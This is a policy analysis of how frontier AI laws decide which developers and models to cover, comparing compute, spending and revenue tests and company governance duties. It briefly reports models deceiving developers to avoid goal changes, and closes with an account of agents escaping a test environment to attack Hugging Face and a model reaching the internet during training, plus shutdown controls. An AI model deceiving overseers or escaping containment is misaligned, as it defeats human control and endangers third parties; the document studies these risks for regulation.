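| *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* | 1.05×10^26, plus any abandoned work | Yes, unless enough of the work was purely for safety |

This is probable rather than certain because neither American text mentions data generation. Both list what the total includes, but the lists may not be complete. A regulator could argue that writing the practice problems was part of the training run, and the developer could argue that it was preparation.

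The FRONTIER Act names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles a question that the 2023 executive order left open. It is less clear about other changes. The U.S. House text counts any "other substantial modification" to an earlier model, but it defines that term as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed. That definition suits the rule on when a developer must publish a new report, but makes little sense in a rule for adding up a model's compute, because the model may not be a frontier model yet.

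Heim and Koessler had good reasons for their narrower count in 2024. Researchers had derived the scaling laws from pretraining, fine-tuning usually added very little compute, and developers fine-tune so often that constant recounting would be a nuisance. The second reason, that fine-tuning adds little, has become much weaker as reinforcement learning has grown. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested, as a compromise, counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Fine-tuning in the example is nearly 19%, so it would count.

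Under the European Commission's rules, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, run failed experiments and safety tests, and train separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. It may also leave out the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation.

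Estimates need to be accurate only to within 30%. In the example, that margin is about 3×10^25 operations, or three times the compute used in the whole data-generation stage. A developer could thus follow the rules in good faith and still report a figure on the wrong side of the threshold. This matters little for a model at ten times the threshold, but a developer whose model is close to it may be able to choose whether to report a figure above or below it.

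Accounting for training compute seems manageable. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, breaks down the compute using the EU's hardware method. It separately lists the chips that ran a second model to grade answers during reinforcement learning, and it uses measurements from actual training runs to estimate the total for the largest model.

All of these rules give every operation the same weight, however, so better accounting won't fix the main weakness of compute as a proxy. Heim and Koessler cite research in which improvements after pretraining were worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. In the example, reinforcement learning adds less than a fifth to the pretraining total, but it could be responsible for most of what makes the model dangerous.

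### Staying below the line

A developer that wants to avoid regulation could lower its compute total in several ways. It could publish its synthetic data, which would bring the total in the example back to 9.5×10^25 under the EU's rules, but few developers would readily give that data to competitors. It could also release a partly trained model and then build on it without counting the compute already used. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes to prevent both by counting the compute used for anything the same developer released within, say, the past six months.

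Distillation is a more natural route because developers already use it to make models cheaper. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* notes that this figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned. The American laws partly deal with this, because a company that trains a parent model above 10^26 operations is covered from then on. But they don't help if the parent model is below the threshold or belongs to someone else. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators assume reusing an earlier model can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, and adjust the total to match.

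A cost limit can strengthen or weaken a compute threshold, depending on how a law combines the two. SB 1047 would have covered only models that exceeded both limits, so a developer could have avoided the law by staying below either one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends covering a model that exceeds either. Keeping both figures low is hard because human-written data is expensive but takes almost no compute, and replacing it with machine-generated data saves money but uses much more compute.

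All of this assumes that developers report honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the figures. Cloud companies could confirm some of them, but not those from a developer that uses its own chips. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, given the chance of being caught. That is plausible for outright fraud but less reassuring about creative accounting, which might be legal.

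Regulators could demand itemized reports and audit them. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would take regulators and developers a lot of work without making anyone safer. They also point out that states with the same compute threshold could count compute differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in another.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds agree that compute is a crude proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler would use it only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. A regulator could still require some precautions immediately, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

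If a compute threshold catches a harmless model, some testing is wasted. Without such a filter, someone would have to test every new model for dangerous abilities. Transformer argues that this would crush start-ups and produce thousands of evaluations of models that nobody seriously suspects of being dangerous.

The EU's system works much like this. A developer whose model is above the threshold can use benchmark results and other evidence to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer must meet its obligations while the European Commission decides, and it can't cite its safeguards as grounds for exemption, since a dangerous model with good safeguards still needs supervision. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The EU can therefore address the o1-mini problem, provided that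 officials notice the model. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model has no similar provision for capable models below 10^26.

Compute thresholds also need updating, and Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving them in either direction. One reason to lower a threshold is that better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. Reasons to raise it are that cheaper computing brings in smaller companies and that experience may show models just above the threshold are harmless. The EU can adjust its threshold in both directions. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. That protects small companies from a sudden expansion of the law, but the official could not lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Another federal bill with a 10^26 threshold would make updates even slower,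 because any new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Inference compute is a harder gap to close. *Beyond Training* finds that none of the compute-threshold regimes it surveyed attaches a duty to inference, although it still treats training thresholds as a useful first screen. Pistillo and Villalobos would add inference to the calculation. But customers often decide how long a model works on a problem and can ask it the same question many times, so the developer can't know before release how much inference compute will be used. A regulator could instead require tests with a generous allowance of inference compute, but it would still need a way to choose which models to test.

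Some dangerous systems need so little compute that no threshold for general-purpose models would catch them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that researchers repurposed to search for toxic molecules. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. The 2023 order tried to address specialized tools in part by setting a separate threshold for biological models. A law on frontier models can reasonably leave such tools to other rules.

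The best argument for using training compute as a threshold may be that the alternatives are worse. The number of parameters doesn't reflect how much data the developer used. "Effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms, tracks ability more closely but is much harder to measure. The number of users gives some indication of how far a failure could spread, but only after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found a better technical property of models to use as a trigger, which is one reason they prefer a trigger based on the company's spending.

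### Triggers based on dangerous capabilities

A law could instead cover any model that can do something dangerous, which is roughly what Newsom's veto message suggested. Such a law would not become outdated when training methods change, because it would be based on the danger itself.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would discourage developers from looking for dangers. Suppose a law covered any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If a developer tested for this ability and found it, the developer would take on expensive duties, while one that never tested could truthfully say it knew of no such ability. Governments and the public learn much of what they know about frontier risks from developers' own research, so they would lose information they can't easily replace.

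A law that covered developers only after tests found their models dangerous might apply too late. Dangerous abilities and tendencies may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and experts disagree about what some tests show. For example, in experiments, models have apparently deceived their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but experts dispute whether models would do this in ordinary use. The law might not apply until such disputes were settled, even though one purpose of regulating frontier developers is to collect the evidence needed to settle them.

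Developers have less incentive to avoid testing if someone else runs the tests. The June 2026 executive order takes this approach to testing for hacking ability, although the government still depends on developers to volunteer early access. The incentive should also be weaker for tests of general ability than for tests of dangerous ability, because developers like to advertise high scores in mathematics and programming. The benchmark-performance clause in the early draft of SB 1047 would therefore have given them less reason to hide what they knew, though it would have been less useful for models that a company never planned to advertise.

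Regulators can combine a compute threshold with a trigger based on test results. Developers above the threshold would have to test their models, and dangerous results could lead to stricter duties. These developers could no longer stay ignorant of a model's dangers by declining to test, but they could still test badly, for instance by giving the model too little time or too few tools to complete tasks it is capable of.

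## Covering developers by their spending or revenue

Legislators who distrust compute thresholds, and who don't want to wait for tests of dangerous abilities, can cover developers by their spending or revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed this in July 2025 and wrote sample wording for a statute. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted revenue tests, and the FRONTIER Act would add a spending test. But under all four texts, a company has duties as a developer only if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, no matter how much it earns or spends.

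### A trigger based on research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording defines "covered artificial intelligence research and development" as any activity intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the express or foreseeable aim of making them able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. The law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such work in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend more than that in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. A legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or require some combination of the two.

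The definition leaves out narrow systems, such as software for processing insurance claims, and seems to leave out the cost of running a finished model for customers. But it covers nearly all the costs of making a general-purpose model, including salaries, data and failed training runs. This avoids many of the disputes about how to count compute. For example, if a developer pays for an older model to write practice problems for a new one, that is spending on developing the new model, whether or not a regulator would call it training.

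The reference to plans matters most for new companies. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion in January and budgets half of it for research that year. The proposed trigger would apply at once. A test that used only last year's figures would not apply until the following January, by which time the company might have trained its first model. But officials would have to establish a company's plans, presumably from its budgets and what it has told investors.

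Ball and Ramakrishnan think a legislature would rarely need to revise such a trigger, because the companies at the frontier (they count five to ten in the United States) change much more slowly than the models. If it did need revising, legislators and officials without technical training could follow what had changed. A high threshold would also exempt start-ups, which would reduce the pressure toward a market of a few large firms, and it would let regulators concentrate their limited time and expertise on the leading developers. A developer might avoid a trigger that depends on known dangers by declining to test its models, but that wouldn't bring its spending below $1 billion.

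The claim that dollar thresholds would rarely need revision is the most open to doubt. AI budgets have grown quickly, and as they grow, a fixed dollar threshold will cover more companies each year, much as a fixed compute threshold does. Still, officials can raise a dollar figure without reopening technical questions.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging any threshold by how early a developer can tell that it applies, how easily people can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can check the result. Companies know their research budgets in advance but learn their revenue only after the year ends. Revenue is easier to measure because accountants have standard rules for it, while someone has to decide how much of a large company's research budget went to general-purpose AI. Outsiders can check revenue when a company publishes its accounts, but a regulator would need legal power to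 inspect a private developer's books. Without such checks, a law may have little effect. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law as a warning about letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them.

### The tests in American laws and bills

The heavier duties in California's SB 53 depend on whether a developer's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version set the figure at $100 million and let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Lawmakers changed both to meet opponents' concerns, according to a September 2025 analysis by an Assembly committee. A dollar figure is easy for legislators to understand and therefore easy to bargain over. The state's Department of Technology must now recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can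 make them.

New York began with something closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, originally applied to any "large developer", defined as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that a model also had to meet a cost test to count as a frontier model. Its compute had to cost more than $100 million, or more than $5 million if the developer had distilled it from a frontier model.

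New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also removed the cost floor and the clause on distilled models, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, however much compute they use.

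Illinois adopted the same compute and revenue tests in SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

Congress has moved in the opposite direction from New York. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, whose main duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, as Roll Call reported. The FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and AI spending to classify developers. A company that trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer", and one that also meets the revenue and spending tests is a "large" or "very large" frontier developer, with duties increasing across the three tiers.

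| Test | Must the company have a model above 10^26 operations? | Money | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | No | More than $1 billion spent on general-purpose AI research | Last calendar year, or planned for this one |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Yes, or one distilled from such a model | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | All years together |
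| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Yes | More than $500 million in revenue | Last calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Yes | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Last 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Yes | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Last 36 months |

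Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, the FRONTIER Act uses a figure of $1 billion, but its spending test is much easier to meet because it counts spending over three years. A company that spent $400 million every year would meet the bill's test in its third year but would never meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's.

The U.S. House bill counts spending when a company pays or owes the money, regardless of how its accountants treat it, so a developer that buys chips for training can't spread the cost over the years it will use them. The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation. In principle, that gives a company just under the threshold a reason to skimp on safety, though such spending is unlikely to determine whether many companies at this scale cross it.

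The bill uses a broad federal definition of AI, so money that a retailer spends on product recommendations probably counts too. This does little harm, because the compute threshold already excludes companies that build only such systems. A law without a compute threshold would have to rely on its definition of AI research to exclude them, which is why Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition is much longer. A developer could also use that definition to argue that it isn't covered, for example by saying that it never aimed for anything like human cognition, though the word "foreseeable" makes this harder to sustain.

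Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce officials could raise the revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, and the same restriction applies to the bill's compute threshold. The restriction is easier to defend for the dollar thresholds, since inflation lowers the real value of a fixed dollar amount every year.

### Four invented companies

Four invented companies show how differently the tests work.

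- A large lab has trained models far above 10^26 operations. Last year it took in $8 billion and spent $12 billion on AI development.
- A research company has trained one model with 2×10^26 operations. It spent $1.2 billion last year, had revenue of $5 million, and had no revenue before that.
- A rich firm takes in $40 billion a year and spends $3 billion of it on developing general-purpose models, but has kept every model below 10^26.
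- A small team spent $20 million distilling another company's model into a capable one of its own, using far fewer than 10^26 operations. It has almost no revenue.

| Company | Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | Applies | Applies in full | Applies, top tier |
| Research company | Applies | Only the lighter duties | Only the lowest tier |
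| Rich firm | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Small team | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The FRONTIER Act's treatment of the research company is the hardest to defend. The company has a model above the compute threshold and has passed the Act's $1 billion spending test, but it stays in the lowest tier because it sells almost nothing. It could go on to spend $20 billion without moving up, as long as it took in no more than $50 million in any three-year period. Yet it might well have one of the "most advanced models" that the bill's lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said the bill focuses on, along with "the largest developers", in a statement carried by Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

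Revenue tests are meant to protect companies that can't afford compliance, but a company that can spend $1.2 billion in a year can afford to write a safety framework. A developer with nothing to sell is also quite likely to use its models only in-house, where outsiders know least about them. New York's original test would have treated the research company as a large developer if its model's compute cost more than $100 million. The 2026 amendment excluded such companies. Congress could close the same gap in the FRONTIER Act by dropping the revenue requirement, or by letting a company qualify for a higher tier through either revenue or spending.

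The rich firm escapes coverage because the state laws and the FRONTIER Act are hybrids, which consider a company's finances only after one of its models has crossed the compute threshold. The firm's models might be very capable, but regulators would have no right to ask about them. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, regulators could find out. If the models turned out to be harmless, the firm would have done some unnecessary paperwork, which is a small burden for a company with $40 billion in revenue.

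This gap may matter less over time. Maldonado reports that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, and that the research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A firm that spends billions on general-purpose models will probably train one of them. All four texts apply as soon as a developer starts such a training run, so the firm would be covered before the model was finished. If present trends continue, the compute threshold will exclude fewer big spenders, and separating leading developers from the rest will depend more on the spending and revenue tests. Fixing the revenue requirement is therefore more urgent than removing the compute threshold.

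None of the current tests covers the small team. Even under the original RAISE Act, its distilled model would have counted as a frontier model if more than $5 million of the team's budget went on compute, but the team would have fallen far short of the $100 million needed to count as a large developer. The distillation clause mattered mainly for smaller models from companies that were already large.

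### Splitting the company

A developer planning to spend $1.8 billion could try to avoid a spending trigger by creating two companies that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has long dealt with this kind of trick. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold owners responsible for what their company owes, and in some bankruptcies they pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labor law sometimes treats several businesses as a single employer, and banking law has tests for whether companies are under common control. There are also so few companies at the frontier that a regulator would easily notice one of them splitting in two.

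The state laws add up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. SB 53's text, as reproduced by AGORA, defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or indirectly. Two subsidiaries of the same parent therefore have their revenue counted together, and a small AI lab owned by a large retailer counts as large.

The FRONTIER Act adds up both revenue and spending across affiliates, but its definition of an affiliate looks like a drafting mistake. It mentions only control through an intermediary, so a literal reading leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court would probably not read it that way, but Congress could remove the doubt by copying California's wording.

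A company could also try to split the training between subsidiaries. Suppose one subsidiary pretrains a model with 8×10^25 operations and a sister company adds 4×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. Training the finished model took 1.2×10^26 operations, which passes SB 53's threshold. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, and neither subsidiary has done so alone. The affiliate rule doesn't combine their compute, because it only adds up revenue. The sister company would face the counterargument that SB 53 counts the original training run together with later changes. New York's law and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* give companies less room to argue that the subsidiaries should be counted separately, because both define a person to include a group of persons acting in concert.

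Affiliate rules do little about companies that are independent of each other. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, points out that thresholds can favor large buyers who outsource the regulated work to smaller, exempt firms. A bank with $30 billion in revenue could pay an independent lab with $50 million in revenue to train a frontier model for it, and the lab would have only the lighter duties. The bank might still count as a developer, since SB 53 includes anyone who "initiated the training" of a frontier model, but it could argue that the lab initiated the training.

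Investments raise a similar difficulty. A cloud company that owns a third of a lab may not control it, and if it rents chips to the lab at a discount, it lowers the lab's recorded spending. A legislature could count discounted computing at its market price. Lawyers know how to write rules for such gaps, and the companies involved are few and prominent, so the risk of evasion is a weak reason to reject a spending or revenue test, though it is a reason to draft one carefully.

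### How well money tracks risk

*More on SB 53* argues, more basically, that a developer's revenue has nothing to do with how dangerous its model is. If the legislature is worried about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, such a model is no safer because a lean start-up trained it. The revenue test also counts income unrelated to AI. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers. If one of them trained a frontier model, it would have the full set of duties, while a start-up with a larger model might not. The post concedes that nearly all of these companies will license a model instead of training one, so the effect on them is mostly theoretical.

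Bommasani and colleagues made a related point in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. They warned against customary measures of company size, such as the number of employees, because leading AI developers can look small by those measures while huge companies that are only experimenting with AI look important. Spending on AI research is a better measure because it is high for a lab with few employees and low for a supermarket chain trying out a chatbot.

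Spending is still a loose guide to danger. A developer might waste $1 billion on failed experiments, or spend most of it on making a model cheaper to run. Two labs with equal budgets might differ greatly in how carefully they guard their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that any such trigger is a proxy, and note that the law routinely uses proxies. The main argument for their trigger is that the companies spending the most are usually the first to try new things, so new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first.

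How closely a trigger needs to track risk depends on the consequences of meeting it. A loose proxy would be hard to justify if passing $1 billion in spending barred a company from releasing a model. Mistakes do less harm if the company has to explain its precautions and report what it finds, as is also true when compute serves only as a first filter.

Thresholds can also distort how companies grow. *More on SB 53* mentions France, where some employment rules begin at fifty employees and affect how firms grow around that size. An AI developer with revenue of $490 million could likewise limit its growth, but it would probably lose far more in sales than it saved in compliance costs. More realistically, a company under a calendar-year test can sometimes stay below the threshold for another year by moving a large payment from December to January. The FRONTIER Act reduces the benefit by recalculating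 a 36-month total on the first day of every month, so delaying a payment by a few weeks postpones coverage by only a few weeks.

### Capable models from smaller developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan take most seriously the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to developers who spend much less than $1 billion. Bommasani and colleagues considered this a reason to avoid company-level thresholds in general, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. In SB 53, the California legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

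How much this matters depends on how long smaller developers take to catch up. Suppose a leading lab spends $1 billion on a model that turns out to have a dangerous ability. Research on compute thresholds suggests that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every nine months. If cost falls in proportion, matching the model would cost $100 million after two and a half years and $20 million after a little over four. Cheaper chips would shorten both periods. Epoch AI's projection also implies that other models will match the scale of training fairly quickly, although some of the 30 models it expects by 2027 will come from the same few companies.

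Distillation can make the wait much shorter. The small team in the example could learn from an existing model instead of waiting four years for better algorithms.

A spending trigger can still help here, because the team probably copied a model from a company the trigger covers. The regulator could require that company to watch for customers who collect huge numbers of the model's answers. This would not help if the company had published the model's weights.

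Revenue tests can miss developers that publish their weights, because a company that gives its models away may earn little from them even when millions of people use them. A spending test measures such a company better, because training costs the same whether or not the developer charges for the model. *SB 53 FAQs*, written when the bill's revenue threshold was still $100 million, explains that the rules treat large developers alike whether or not they publish their weights, and that the high threshold exempts small open-source developers. That exemption seems reasonable for most of them, but not for one that publishes a dangerous model.

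Covering foreign developers is easier than enforcing the rules against them. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, in whole or in part, and the FRONTIER Act applies to companies in interstate or foreign commerce, so neither is limited to American companies. A lab that belongs to a large foreign technology company could meet the revenue tests through its parent. But American officials would find a foreign lab's research budget about as hard to verify as its training compute, and they might have no way to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

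Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the biggest spenders may not be enough if dangerous models become common, but they argue that it would still be necessary. The leading developers would still have the most capable models, which might bring dangers that weaker models don't, such as skilled deception during training. Requiring these developers to report dangerous abilities when they find them would also give governments some warning before smaller developers reach the same point. A few months might be enough to fix some software and alert hospitals, but it would rarely be enough for Congress to pass a law. With less warning, governments would need to have more of their response ready in advance.

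Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. They say a separate company-based law could work if only a manageable number of companies could build a certain kind of dangerous model, but they doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defense.

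A legislature could also let the regulator designate a developer that falls below every threshold if there is good evidence that its models are dangerous. The regulator could gather some of that evidence without the developer's help, because anyone can download and test a model with published weights. Designation would come too late for that model, but it would bring the developer under the law before it trained the next one.

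## Risk management, governance and safety culture as legal duties

After deciding which developers to cover, a legislature must decide how much to regulate their management. The lightest duty is disclosure, which requires a developer to publish or report certain facts but not to change how it operates. Disclosure can still change behavior, because few companies want to admit publicly that they have no plan for model theft.

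A law can require a developer to write a safety framework, which sets out how it will find, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. A stricter law would also specify who inside the company must do this work. Large banks usually divide risk management into three jobs. The executives who run each business are responsible for the risks it creates. A chief risk officer, who runs none of those businesses, monitors the risks and can take disagreements to the board. Internal auditors check whether the executives and the risk officer are doing their jobs. If an AI developer were organized this way, the people whose pay depends on launching a model would not be the only ones judging whether it is ready.

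Other duties deal with individual employees. Whistleblower protection lets employees report a danger, or a false statement made to the government, without losing their jobs. Security duties make the company guard against theft by its own staff as well as by outside hackers, for example by vetting new employees and limiting who can copy model weights. A duty to foster a safety culture is probably the most intrusive, because it concerns habits. A company can have a risk officer, an audit team and a hotline while its engineers still believe that raising a problem just before a launch would end their careers.

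### Dangers apart from released models

The main argument for these duties, made by Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that no test of a model would reveal some dangers, such as the theft of an algorithmic secret. Suppose a lab discovers a training method that cuts the compute needed for a given result by 90 percent. The method might fit on a few pages. A spy who copies those pages can help train an equally capable model elsewhere, with or without safeguards, and the lab's own models will score the same on tests as before.

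The lab already has a commercial reason to protect the method, but if the method were stolen, it would lose only its lead over competitors, while the public would bear the risk of whatever the thief builds. The lab will therefore tend to spend less on security than the public would want.

Sabotage and bad governance can both create risk without changing a model. An employee who secretly disables the system that monitors a lab's AI agents doesn't change the agents' test results. Similarly, a company's models don't immediately become more dangerous if it dissolves its safety committee. The harm comes months later, when a test result conflicts with a launch date and nobody has the authority to object. Internal deployment does involve a model, but the company may never release it.

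Even if all these failures eventually do harm through some model, a regulator could wait and deal with that model only if it ended up within the regulator's reach. A foreign government that stole a training method, for example, would not apply to an American agency for approval. Company-wide duties still can't replace testing models, because whether a lab's monitoring is good enough depends partly on how skilled its models are at avoiding it.

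### Duties under the three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing their approach to ten matters, according to the text reproduced on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy. Some concern models, such as how the developer decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous and which safeguards it then applies. Others concern the company, including its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased weights, its internal governance, and its handling of risks from models used in-house. The developer must review the framework every year.

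The law leaves most of a framework's content to the developer. The framework must describe "internal governance practices", but the law does not require a chief risk officer, an internal audit team or a board committee.

SB 53 is much more specific about whistleblowers. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. If an employee proves that illegal retaliation contributed to a dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

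New York's RAISE Act has almost the same list of ten matters, but its wording is slightly stricter because a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will administer the law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners and three contacts. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. This is closer to registration than to a licence, because the office does not have to find the company safe before accepting the statement. The act has no whistleblower section.

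From 2028, Illinois SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance with the law and their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. The version that passed the state Senate, published by the Illinois General Assembly, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and bars payment that depends on the result. It also requires them to assess whether the developer has put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them real power. The audit comes closer than any other duty in the three laws to examining how a company actually runs, although the auditor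 mostly compares the developer with its own framework.

The fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to face it. Morrison Foerster reported that New York's 2026 amendment cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois set its maximum at $3 million per violation, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a news report published before the governor signed the bill.

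The laws also deal unevenly with dangers that don't come from released models. All three lists cover the theft of unreleased weights, including by insiders, but none mentions algorithmic secrets. A developer has to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign government copied a lab's best model and kept it for later use, the lab might not have to report it. Legislators could fix this by removing a few words from the definition of a critical safety incident.

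### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers that don't sign have to show this some other way.

The code's chapter on safety and security regulates a company's internal governance much more extensively than the American laws do. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring the managers, and assuring the board that the arrangement works. The code suggests a board committee for oversight, a chief risk officer for monitoring, and a head of internal audit for assurance. The chief risk officer must not also run research or product development. The company must give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and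 computing power.

Signatories also commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. Under the code, signs of such a culture include staff being able to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, employees saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company telling workers about its whistleblower policy every year. It is hard to know whether surveys and similar evidence can measure a culture.

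The table separates the duties that concern the company from those that concern each model. The Illinois entries follow the Senate's version, except for the audit.

| Duty | Concerns | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | Each model | Public, by the time of release | Public, by the time of release | Public, by the time of release | To the EU's AI Office, by the time of release |
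| Report of a serious incident | Each model | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Safety framework | Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regular summaries of risk from internal use | Company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agency accepts | No separate summary |
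| Responsibility up to the board | Company | Developer describes its own arrangements | Developer describes its own arrangements | Same, and the auditor assesses them | Yes, with specific roles |
| Whistleblower protection | Company | Yes | Not in this act | Yes | Only as a sign of a healthy risk culture |
| Audit of the company | Company | No | No | Yearly and independent, from 2028 | Internal, with outside assurance where appropriate |
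| Safety culture | Company | No | No | No | Yes |

The safety framework is partly entity-based and partly product-based. The company must have a single framework for all its frontier models, but much of that framework covers testing and protecting each model.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. A regulator that reviewed only models awaiting release would not have reviewed this one.

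OpenAI's first response, announced in August, was to stop reinforcement learning on its newest planned release for two weeks and postpone its largest planned training run. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources toward safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. That level comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary safety policy that requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, even if the company has no plans to release it.

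On September 20, a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the company did not stop the job for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and closed the gap.

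In this case detection was quick, but stopping the job was slow. How fast a company can stop a job depends on who has the authority to do it and what tools they have, which a test of the model would not reveal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes a system called Control Room that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not rely on researchers writing an off switch into their own code. If Control Room fails, the output of frontier research models also stops.

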